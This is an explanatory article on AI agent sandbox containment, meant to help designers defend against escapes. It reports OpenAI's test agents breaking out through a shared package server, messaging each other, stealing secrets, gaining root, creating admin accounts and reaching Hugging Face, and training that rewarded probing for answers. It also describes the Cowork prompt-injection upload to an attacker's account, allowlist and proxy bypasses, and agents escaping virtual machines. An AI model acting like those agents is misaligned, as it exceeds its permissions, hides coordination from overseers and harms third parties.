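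The later agents didn't have to repeat the original break-in, and nobody had to keep a hidden program running on the server. Deleting the first agents' containers and accounts wouldn't have helped, because the server would have accepted new credentials as long as it trusted the stolen key.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data.

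At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI started to shut down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They also used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of Artifactory's container and gain root on the host machine, and became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud.

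On July 9, root access gave the agent no way past the network controls. OpenAI says that root access on the machine running Artifactory, however, let agents move through the connected environment. That machine had far more connections and useful credentials than the first.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to an attack on its systems. According to Willison, this was how OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

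### Was the software to blame?

JFrog has fixed nine previously unknown flaws in the version of Artifactory that customers run themselves and credited OpenAI's models with finding them, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. Only some stages of the incident depended on such flaws.

| What the agents gained | Did it need a flaw in Artifactory? | How sharing the server helped |
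|---|---|---|
| Messages in May | No | Agents could read what others had written |
| Internet access in May and July | Yes | The server had network access that the containers lacked |
| Administrator control in June | Yes | The shared credential gave them a starting point |
| Messages after the rebuild | No, only permission to install packages | Agents could see what others had added to the cache |
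| A replaced container image | Yes | Other workloads could request the image from the same cache |
| A new administrator credential on July 19 | No new one | Files from an earlier run were still readable |

Perfect software would probably have kept these agents off the internet, and so away from Hugging Face. It would not have stopped the messages.

JFrog, which sells the package server software, concludes that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. It says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and only the day after the tests resumed. Faster repairs are better, but in this case the agents found new flaws about as quickly as people fixed the old ones.

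### Was it the shared server?

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic isolation failure, because every agent could reach a shared component with network access. Horatau argues OpenAI should have assumed that an agent would eventually take over anything it could reach, and limited the damage in advance.

This seems to be the best single explanation of how the agents got so far. The server connected the containers to each other and to the internet, and it kept what earlier agents had left. Writable storage was only part of the problem, since the agents still communicated after OpenAI removed the shared credential. Even with all its flaws, Artifactory would have contained nearly everything in the table if it had had no network access and each test had used a separate copy. That setup would also have been much less convenient, because somebody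 would have had to load the packages beforehand.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to step in before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory to pass messages and move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) treats both events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

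OpenAI's response to the July outage took too narrow a view of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Other people at the company had known about the board for weeks. The rebuild therefore dealt with the familiar problem of a compromised server but left the agents with another way to communicate.

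The warnings may have started earlier. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a September 29 New York Times report about two employees who told executives months before the incident that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees say that executives wanted the tests to move as quickly as possible and added no security measures. They complained about monitoring in general, which doesn't show that anyone foresaw trouble with the package server. But better monitoring might well have helped, since OpenAI says that the system it now uses to check models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

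### Training that rewarded probing

OpenAI also found that it had been rewarding this kind of behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. The task with the browser that ran as root ended the same way. Such probing became more common over part of the training.

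The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly flat during training, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents got into the habit while training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps, and carried it over to settings where it wasn't allowed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its explanations for the incident. An agent that could get credit for reporting a broken task would have had less reason to search the network.

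Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra considers it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing the test environment, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary, and notes that the company's report contains almost none of the models' reasoning.

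Horatau and Cotra disagree less than it seems. Training helps explain why so many agents looked for a way out, and the shared server explains why finding one helped them all. I expect better training to reduce the number of attempts, but checking whether two containers share a server is far easier than checking whether a model will ever look for a way out. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the behavior wasn't confined to one experimental model.

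### The safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the protections in its products. There, classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests, the model has standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. In experiments after the incident, the software and instructions from its products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

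These are large effects, though the results are preliminary and come from OpenAI. A hundredfold reduction in the 1,200 agents on the message board would still have left about a dozen, and one agent was enough to start the board.

OpenAI had left the classifiers off to measure the most the models could do. A test like that puts the least restricted version of a model in the sandbox and gives it a reason to attack software, so the sandbox has to contain it without relying on the model's other safeguards.

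## Why can data leave through an approved network destination?

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a package server that their containers had permission to use. Most working sandboxes can also contact a few servers that belong to other companies, such as a package registry, a code-hosting site and the provider of the AI model. An egress allowlist limits which servers the sandbox can contact, but it usually doesn't limit whose account on those servers receives the data.

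### How an egress allowlist works

Vercel, a cloud hosting company, runs sandboxes in microVMs and filters their network traffic. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that the filter runs on the host, where guest root can't change it. With an allowlist in place, a connection to a website goes roughly like this:

1. A program in the guest looks up the numerical address for a name, such as api.example.com. It uses DNS, the internet's directory of names, and the filter applies the allowlist to these lookups too.
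2. The program opens a connection to that address. Web traffic is normally encrypted, but the program first sends the server's name unencrypted, because one machine may host many sites.
3. The filter compares this name with the list and refuses the connection if the name isn't there.
4. If the name is on the list, the filter passes the encrypted traffic back and forth without decrypting it.

Vercel's sandboxes can contact the whole internet by default, so a developer has to turn this protection on. An empty allowlist blocks everything, which is safer than allowing everything. Tuttle's examples of mistakes that researchers have recently found in sandboxes include empty allowlists that let everything through.

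The filter also has to cover every kind of traffic. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded DNS lookups for any name. A lookup can carry data out in the name itself, because a domain's owner can see lookups for names under it. Docker now applies the network policy to lookups as well.

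The program itself supplies the name in step 2. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that a program can give an approved name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection. The filter can't detect this mismatch, though many hosting companies reject such requests. Vercel suggests approving narrow names whose servers host nothing else.

### What the filter can't see

Suppose the list of approved destinations includes an online storage service, and the agent uploads a file there. The request contains the name of the function (upload, download or delete), a key that identifies an account, and the file, all encrypted. The filter sees only the server's name and the amount of data, so an upload to the user's account looks the same as an upload to a stranger's. The amount of data is weak evidence of a leak, because a coding agent routinely sends whole files to its AI model.

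Signed-in browser sessions have the same problem, since a list that permits a mail website permits mail to anyone.

### The Cowork upload

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a theft of this kind. The user connected a folder of confidential property documents and gave Cowork a file that appeared to contain a skill for analyzing them. The file also held hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to that account, and at no point did Cowork ask the user for approval.

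Cowork allowed connections only to a short list of destinations, partly to prevent data theft (Willison, 2026). The list had to include the address of Anthropic's servers because Cowork can't function without them. But the same address accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer, and the key in a request determines which account receives the file, so a file uploaded with an attacker's key goes to the attacker's account. Cowork's proxy checked the destination and let such an upload through. Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly and yet the data was exfiltrated.

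PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It also got Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better, to leak customer records the same way. It did not report a success rate for either model.

Anthropic lists the case among the risks it missed. But according to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. If so, Anthropic knew about the route but probably underestimated how much it would matter in a product that works on people's own folders.

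Anthropic came to see each entry on its allowlist as a "capability grant" rather than just a permitted destination, because approving an address gives the agent every function available there. For example, a code-hosting site that the developer approved for downloads may also accept uploads and public comments from anyone with an account. Docker's default wildcard for Google's APIs therefore grants many capabilities. Docker advises users to remove entries they don't need.

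### Tying requests to the session

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so hidden instructions can no longer direct an upload to an attacker's account. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent. Those servers can presumably contact addresses that aren't on Cowork's approved list.

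The table compares this fix with weaker checks.

| What the proxy checks | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The server's name | Connections to servers that aren't on the list | Any function, with anyone's account |
| The name and the function | Functions the task doesn't need | Approved functions, with anyone's account |
| The name and the session's own token | Requests that use someone else's account | Anything the session's token permits |

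Checking which function a request calls would have stopped PromptArmor's upload only if Cowork never needed to upload files itself. Checking the request's token works even if Cowork does need to upload files, but the proxy must be able to read the request and recognize the right token. That was fairly easy for Anthropic because it issues the tokens. A company that approves twenty outside services would have to learn how each one identifies an account. Anthropic's check also runs inside the guest, so an agent with root access there could tamper with it.

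Anthropic also concludes that the software a company builds for itself is often its weakest layer. It says its hypervisor and system call filters had been dependable, while its custom proxy failed. The case is only modest evidence for this conclusion, because the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad. A proxy with decades of testing would have let the same file through under the same rule.

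### An approved server that contacts another

An allowlist also relies on approved servers not to pass data on. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a way around the filter in Vercel Sandbox that the AI security startup AIR published in October 2026. In AIR's demonstration, the sandbox sent an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that computers use to verify identities. The certificate caused that server to contact one controlled by the attacker, and this contact leaked information. The sandbox itself connected only to the approved server, which the filter permitted.

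The approved server was a confused deputy, like OpenAI's package server. Under Lampson's rule, the operator must either confine every approved server or trust it not to pass anything on. Vercel can't confine other companies' servers, which helps explain why Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, called the leak very hard to patch.

Vercel's response is known only through Hoffman, who said the company needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately reply to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack but couldn't rule that out.

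Vercel's firewall can already decrypt traffic to chosen destinations and open a new connection to the server. This might keep an agent's certificate from reaching the server, though neither company has said so. Doing it for every destination would also require extra configuration, because programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates don't accept the firewall's by default.

### Using a secret without holding it

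Like Docker's proxy, Vercel's firewall can add the user's key to a request on the host, so the guest contains no key to steal. But while the agent is running, it can still use the key. If the key permits deleting every project in a company's account, the agent can delete them all by sending requests for the firewall to authenticate. Tuttle therefore recommends giving even these keys only the permissions the task requires. Vercel also lets developers choose which requests get the key, so a program can, for example, submit results to a service without being able to read other records there.

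A rule that adds a key only to certain requests doesn't block the others. Vercel sends those to the approved server unchanged, so they could carry an attacker's key, as in the Cowork case. To prevent this, the developer has to add a final rule that refuses every other request.

Docker had a related flaw in October 2026. Its proxy added the user's key to a request but could leave in a second key supplied by the sandbox. According to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of flaws in the product, the proxy removed other credentials only if they matched known placeholder values. Some services could therefore treat the request as coming from an attacker's account and send any data in it to that account. Anthropic's proxy is stricter and rejects any request that lacks the one permitted token.

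### When the proxy gives the key away

Keeping a key on the host protects it only if the proxy sends it to the right place. On November 30, 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs reported a flaw in Docker Sandboxes involving kits, which are packaged configurations for agents. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* explains that after a developer approved a legitimate kit once, a later update could send the developer's real key to an attacker.

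When the developer approved the kit's use of a service, Docker recorded which destinations could receive the key. But the proxy didn't enforce that record when it inserted the key, according to Docker's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026). The updated kit could name a new destination, and the proxy would send the key there. The key never entered the sandbox, as Docker had promised, but the host sent it to the attacker.

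SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, and that the logs did not show that the proxy had inserted a key. Docker rated the flaw as medium severity and fixed it in version 0.55.0. The attack worked only if the developer had already approved the service and then ran the altered kit, but running an updated kit is not unusual.

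Sometimes credentials reach the guest by accident. Daytona, which provides sandboxes for running code, found in April 2026 that its proxy had been passing users' credentials into sandboxes along with incoming requests. A stolen credential had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox, including access to the organization's other sandboxes. Custom sandbox images without sudo weren't affected, which suggests that an attacker needed root in the guest to get the leaked credential.

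Daytona (2026) fixed the proxy within five hours of receiving the report, and the proxy now removes the credential before a request enters the sandbox. Daytona noted that its audit logs would have shown a thief's actions as ordinary activity. Anthropic gives the same warning about agents that leak data through approved services. The log shows only a successful, authorized request, so investigators may find little evidence afterwards.

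### When the user gives the instruction

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an employee pasted a colleague's prompt into Claude Code, which sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Unlike these other attacks, the exercise did not rely on hiding instructions from the user or abusing a flaw.

Anthropic repeated a single prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked, not how often Claude complies with such requests in general. The result is still very different from Claude Opus 4.7's on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, where single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic's explanation of the exercise would account for much of the gap. Its defenses in the model are designed to detect actions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied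 the instructions, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script. Some would have, though a careful one might have asked why a routine task required sending keys to an outside server. Better training could make Claude ask this more often, but a limit in the environment doesn't depend on anyone asking.

Keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would protect the keys better than blocking the outgoing request, because an agent that can't read the file can't send the keys anywhere. A network rule would have stopped this prompt because it used an outside address, but an attacker who chose an approved service might have got through, as PromptArmor did.

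After the exercise, Anthropic employees shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

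## How well does the virtual machine boundary itself hold?

The failures described so far bypassed the hypervisor. SharedRoot, for example, needed only guest root and an overly broad mount. But hypervisors can have flaws too, and such a flaw could let an agent take over the host even if the host shared no folders, caches or credentials with it.

### What a guest can attack

On Linux, two programs usually divide the hypervisor's work. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, runs the guest and keeps its memory separate. An ordinary process on the host, such as Firecracker, supplies the virtual devices. Many virtual machines instead use QEMU, an open-source program that can imitate a wide range of hardware.

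A root user in the guest controls everything the guest sends to its virtual devices, and code on the host must process it all, including network packets, disk requests and images for a virtual screen. Each enabled feature therefore enlarges the attack surface, the host code that a root user could search for bugs.

QEMU's *Security* describes every guest as potentially malicious and says a bug in a virtual device could let one escape. An escaped guest starts with only the rights of the QEMU process, so QEMU's developers want that process to run under an unprivileged account and the host's kernel to restrict it further. A flaw in KVM is more serious because KVM is part of the host's kernel, which enforces those limits.

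QEMU's security guarantee covers only some of its virtual machine types and devices. By default, QEMU lets people use the others without a warning, but they can configure it to block them.

Researchers have found serious flaws in each of these layers:

- In 2021, Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, described an escape that relied on a flaw in KVM alone. Wilhelm knew of no earlier public account of a KVM escape that didn't need a bug in a program such as QEMU.
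- In July 2026, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another KVM flaw, called Januscape. It had been in the kernel for 16 years, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026). It threatens hosts that let untrusted guests run virtual machines of their own.
- Firecracker had a flaw in the code that its virtual devices use to communicate with the guest. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) explains that guest root could crash Firecracker and, under extra conditions, might run code on the host. An agent with an ordinary guest account would first have had to become root.

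### SandboxEscapeBench: escaping from containers

The first systematic measurement of AI agents' ability to escape a sandbox tested escape from containers, not virtual machines. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape tasks, in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark. The model gets a shell in a container, usually as root, and has to read a file outside it. The container runs in a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined by the virtual machine.

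The researchers planted a known weakness in every task. Eight tasks concern the container software and its settings, six concern the kernel, and four concern Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The researchers told each model to escape but not which weakness to look for, and gave it five attempts at each task.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
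| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

Large models did well on the easiest tasks, which the researchers thought a security professional could solve in under half an hour. These tasks included containers with writable mounts of the host or access to the Docker Engine, both common mistakes in real tools. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty, but neither solved any tasks in the two hardest groups. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

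GPT-5.2's low score may partly reflect reluctance. It refused four of the 18 tasks at first, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget. A designer shouldn't treat the score as the limit of the model's ability, because a differently worded request might get a different answer.

The models also found four routes that the researchers hadn't intended. Two of these used default login credentials that the researchers, who build sandboxes professionally, had mistakenly left on the surrounding virtual machine.

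Newer models beat these results within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's attack had crashed it. If it made all 90 attempts, about 84% succeeded. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, so the improvement isn't entirely due to better models.

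The benchmark shows that models can find a vulnerability in a container when there is one. It can't measure how many real containers have vulnerabilities, and Marchand and colleagues excluded hypervisor escapes from it.

### Trail of Bits' test of a virtual machine

In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits tried the same kind of challenge on a virtual machine. The company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes the test. OpenAI had given Trail of Bits early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model for security work. Dinaburg told an agent running on the model to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine and read a file on the host. The host was Dinaburg's development computer, which ran Debian 12, an older Linux release that still gets security updates.

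After each round, Dinaburg updated the host further and let the agent try again.

| Round | State of the host | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debian 12, without the fix for Januscape | The host froze after about an hour, and the agent didn't get the file |
| 2 | Debian 12 with all its updates | The agent escaped, using bugs that developers had fixed but Debian 12 still contained |
| 3 | The newest QEMU and networking library, with only the features Dinaburg needed | The agent escaped, using three previously unknown flaws and one that Debian hadn't yet fixed |

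The first round is better described as a near miss, though Trail of Bits counts all three as escapes. The agent did write its own attack on Januscape when no public one existed. It worked for about 12 hours with very little help, dropping approaches that failed and trying others. Dinaburg mainly restarted the computer when it froze.

Dinaburg also had the agent attack Firecracker. The agent froze the host again by exploiting kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, but it didn't escape. Trail of Bits thinks it might have escaped with more time.

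The test has several limits:

- It covered one computer and one researcher's settings.
- Dinaburg told the model to escape and gave it permission to do anything in the guest.
- The agent started on the host and logged in to the guest from there, so that it could keep working when the guest crashed. This may have made it easier to learn about the host's software, and it made cheating possible, though Dinaburg could check how the final attack worked.
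- The host ran without the kernel's usual protections against processor flaws. The agent tried to take advantage of this but found the results too unreliable, so it probably didn't decide the outcome.
- Even in the third round, the host used Debian's kernel instead of the newest one.

These limits make it hard to estimate how often a typical virtual machine would fail. They are less of a problem for judging whether an agent can escape at all, because many developers run an ordinary virtual machine on a slightly outdated computer.

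Two failed attempts also support the case for removing features and adding limits on the host. The agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it, because Dinaburg had set up the virtual machine without a display. It also found a way to misuse a printing service on the host, but rules in the host's kernel blocked that service from accessing the files the agent needed.

### Firecracker since August

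Vercel, whose sandboxes run on Firecracker, offered $1 million in bounties, payable only for attacks that demonstrably broke the virtual machine boundary. The company assumes that an attacker already has full control of the guest's kernel, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Before the offer, its chief technology officer had an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) attack the sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the model studied the guest's kernel and built its own copy of the setup to test ideas, but didn't escape.

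The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a flaw in Linux's networking code that let a guest read the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time. Yibelo demonstrated this on Vercel's live service, and Vercel confirmed it. Nobody in the challenge showed that they could read a customer's files or secrets. On pwn.ai's own machines, which copied Vercel's setup, the flaw could also crash the host or give the attacker administrator control of it.

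GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident, did most of the reasoning. People directed the investigation and checked its findings, so this was less autonomous than Trail of Bits' test. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), a Russian-language news item, reports that in November pwn.ai published a Firecracker escape based on the flaw, with root access on the host. Firecracker's record in the August test is therefore already outdated as evidence that models can't help anyone escape it.

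The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker. The kernel handles packets that leave the guest with the same general code it uses for all other traffic. Firecracker's short list of virtual devices gives attackers fewer targets, but it can't remove mistakes from the host kernel. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and repaired it with a single change, which the developer who wrote it described as only a partial defense.

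### Can a virtual machine still be trusted?

Trail of Bits concludes that people can no longer assume "a mere VM" will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that relying on one "won't work." InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) instead treats the problem as one of maintenance, emphasizing rapid patching and virtualization software with a small attack surface.

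The optimistic argument is that virtual machines could become safer if people keep using AI models to find and fix their flaws. The models don't create the flaws they find. A hypervisor contains a limited number of them, and its developers can use the same models to find them before attackers do. Trail of Bits reported the new flaws it found, and Vercel's challenge led to a fix that protects every Linux host that installs it.

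A fix protects only the computers that have it. In the second round of Trail of Bits' test, Dinaburg had installed every update that Debian 12 offered, but those updates didn't include the developers' fixes for two bugs. One of the bugs had no security identifier, so even a careful administrator might never have known that its fix mattered. An agent can read the developers' list of changes and work out which computers still lack the fixes.

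It is also unclear how many flaws remain. Januscape remained for 16 years in some of the most closely studied code in the world. But for most of that time, models could not search code as well as they can now, so its age is weak evidence of how long similar flaws will last in the future.

Edera thinks that patching leaves the underlying design problem in place. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* argues that Firecracker still exposes the guest to a large host kernel that every other guest shares, and that a hypervisor should imitate as little hardware as possible. Edera has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a competing hypervisor, and it cites a Trail of Bits audit of its product with no high-priority findings, which is weaker evidence than surviving a public challenge. But it published the argument before PwnEscape, which was the kind of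 flaw it had warned about.

In practice, the two sides agree on most things. Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker, faster updates, fewer features and tighter permissions. The title of its piece is broader than its conclusion, which concerns an "off-the-shelf" virtual machine. Nobody in the dispute proposes going back to plain containers. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's NCSC that a hypervisor should be the bare minimum, with further limits inside it. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* calls microVMs the stronger boundary but recommends other defenses around them.

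They differ on whether a small, promptly updated virtual machine can be the only barrier. The evidence since August favors Trail of Bits. Pwn.ai found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox and considered it better protected than the industry norm, yet the host's memory still leaked. The leak took specialists, a strong model and a large prize, so it doesn't mean an ordinary agent could easily do the same.

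### Agents told to escape, and agents that aren't

An agent that has to fix a failing test has no reason to spend 12 hours looking for flaws in KVM. If it goes beyond its task, a writable folder or a shared server is nearly always an easier way out. In July, OpenAI's agents gained root on the virtual machine around their sandbox, but they reached the internet through the package server.

An agent doing everyday work can still become an attacker. A prompt injection could tell it to escape, and Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox just to finish a task. OpenAI's agents were told to attack a test target and also attacked systems they hadn't been told to touch.

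A designer can separate the two questions with a simple formula:

expected escapes = number of runs × chance that a run attempts an escape × chance that an attempt succeeds

Tests like Trail of Bits' help estimate how often an escape attempt succeeds. Testers have to instruct the model to escape, because otherwise it would make too few attempts to measure the success rate. Records of everyday use help estimate how often a run leads to a serious attempt. As an invented example, suppose one run in a million leads to a serious attempt and one attempt in ten succeeds. A developer who runs an agent a thousand times a year should expect one escape in 10,000 years, while a cloud company with a billion runs a year should expect 100 escapes every year. The same virtual machine can therefore be adequate on a laptop and inadequate for a large service.

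An agent is probably much more likely to try to escape in a cybersecurity test like OpenAI's, so evidence that coding assistants rarely try is of little use in choosing a sandbox for such a test.

Failed escape attempts can also do harm. The agent in Trail of Bits' test never got out of Firecracker, but it froze the host, which on a cloud server would have stopped every other customer's sandbox on the same machine. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure for the agent, partly because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention. That attention helps only if somebody investigates the crash before restarting the machine and letting the agent continue.

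## What does a better-contained sandbox look like, and what does it cost?

A stronger hypervisor adds little containment when agents share most of the resources they use. Suppose a software company runs 20 coding agents on its server, each with root access in its own virtual machine. All 20 work in one repository, which the server shares with them through a writable mount. They install libraries from a shared package cache that any of them can add to. They all use the same token to log in to the code host, the website where the company keeps its official repositories. A firewall inside each virtual machine allows connections to the cache, the code host and the AI model's provider.

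### What the 20 agents share

Before changing anything, the team lists what an agent can alter and who might later rely on it.

| Shared writable resource | Who relies on it later | Who enforces its limits |
|---|---|---|
| The mounted repository | The other 19 agents, and developers whose editors and build tools open it | The server keeps agents inside this folder, but they can change anything in it |
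| The package cache | Every agent, developer and build job that installs from it | The cache server, which lets every agent write |
| The company's official repositories | Colleagues, customers and the service that builds releases | The code host, which accepts whatever the shared token permits |
| Public pages and strangers' accounts on the code host | Anyone on the internet | The code host, since the firewall checks only the server's name |
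| A guest's disk, if the team keeps it between tasks | The next task on that machine | The guest's kernel, which the agent controls |

The firewall adds less than it seems to, because an agent with guest root can delete its rules and contact the whole internet.

With 20 agents, there are 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of one agent that goes wrong and another that it might affect. The mount, the cache and the token each connect all 380 pairs, so closing only one of them would still leave every agent exposed to every other.

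### A fresh copy for every run

The team removes the mount. Before each run, a program on the server copies the latest version of the repository onto a new guest's disk. An agent can now damage its copy without affecting anyone else's, and no editor on the host opens the files while the agent works. The agent also can no longer use root in the guest to reach the server's files, as it could in the SharedRoot escape.

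The agent can still read everything in the copy, including any password a developer committed by mistake. Leaving out the project's history makes copying faster and excludes secrets that remain only in old versions of the files. But some tasks need the history, such as finding which change broke a test.

The agents also can no longer see each other's unfinished work, so two of them may fix the same bug in different ways, and a person then has to choose between the fixes. With the shared mount, one agent might have overwritten the other's fix, so the team already had part of this problem.

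### Getting the results out

If an agent has a token for publishing its work, it can publish anything the token allows. In the new design, the agent only saves commits on the guest's disk. An export program outside the guest collects them and submits them to the code host as a proposed change for someone to review. The export program picks the repository and branch, because an agent that could choose them might turn the program into another confused deputy.

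As in Docker's clone mode, the commits can still include build files and editor tasks, so the team flags any change to those for closer reading. The team runs automated tests in another disposable machine that holds no publishing credentials. A reviewer can miss a subtle bug, whether the agent introduced it by accident or on an attacker's instructions.

The export program has to read files that a hostile agent may have prepared, and the agent could exploit a bug in the program to take control of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger isolation both for code a model writes and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. The team can likewise run the export program in its own small virtual machine and let it propose changes but not merge them.

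### A package mirror that agents can't change

A mirror with a fixed collection of packages replaces the cache. A job downloads the versions listed in the reviewed lockfile, verifies their checksums and adds them to the mirror. Agents can't trigger this job. They can only download from the mirror, and their package managers check the files again. An agent could switch off that second check, but only in its own guest. This setup stops the kind of cache poisoning that hit TanStack.

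The mirror must not fetch packages on request. OpenAI's agents passed messages and reached the internet through a server that did this, even after they lost their shared credential. The team's mirror therefore has no internet connection, and a separate machine supplies it with new packages.

Twenty agents can still attack the package mirror's software. The team could avoid running a server by putting the packages on a disk image that the hypervisor attaches to each guest as read-only. This is probably the better choice for one project, although every update needs a new image. The images would become hard to manage at a company with hundreds of projects.

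Neither version protects against packages that were malicious from the start, though waiting a few days before adding new releases would catch some of them.

### A credential for each machine

The agents no longer need a token for the code host, because programs outside the virtual machines copy the repository in and take the results out. The agents still need access to the AI model, so each virtual machine gets its own credential that allows only this access and works for one run.

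When all 20 agents used one token, the team would have had to replace it for all of them if it leaked, and couldn't tell from the logs which agent had done what. Now the team can cancel one machine's access without interrupting the others. The agent can still misuse its credential until the run ends. The program that issues credentials also becomes a valuable target, as the signing key on OpenAI's package server was, so the agents must have no connection to that program.

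Anthropic treats whose permissions an agent should have as an open question, and suggests that the answer may combine an identity for the agent with permissions from its user. Separate identities seem safer for 20 agents working overnight, because no single developer is responsible for all of them and each needs far less than a developer's full permissions.

### Network rules outside the guest

The team moves its network rules to a proxy on the server, where guest root can't change them. The team also removes the code host from the list of allowed destinations, so an agent can't upload the source code to a stranger's account there. Only the mirror and the model provider remain. The proxy rejects any request to the provider that lacks the requesting machine's own credential, which blocks the route that PromptArmor used against Cowork.

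The proxy also has to block lookups of unapproved names and connections between guests. The proxy could still contain a mistake, and an approved server could still pass data to someone else.

### Deleting the machine

After exporting the results, the server cancels the credential and deletes the guest. Deleting the guest removes altered system files, background programs and any notes the agent left for later runs. It can't retrieve data that has already left the guest or undo a change that somebody has merged.

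Deleting the virtual machine makes it harder to find out why a run failed. The team can keep the disks of failed runs for a week, disconnected from everything, and open them only inside another disposable machine.

With these measures in place, one agent can affect another only through a change that a person has merged or through a flaw in something the agents still share, such as the proxy or the hypervisor.

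### What OpenAI changed

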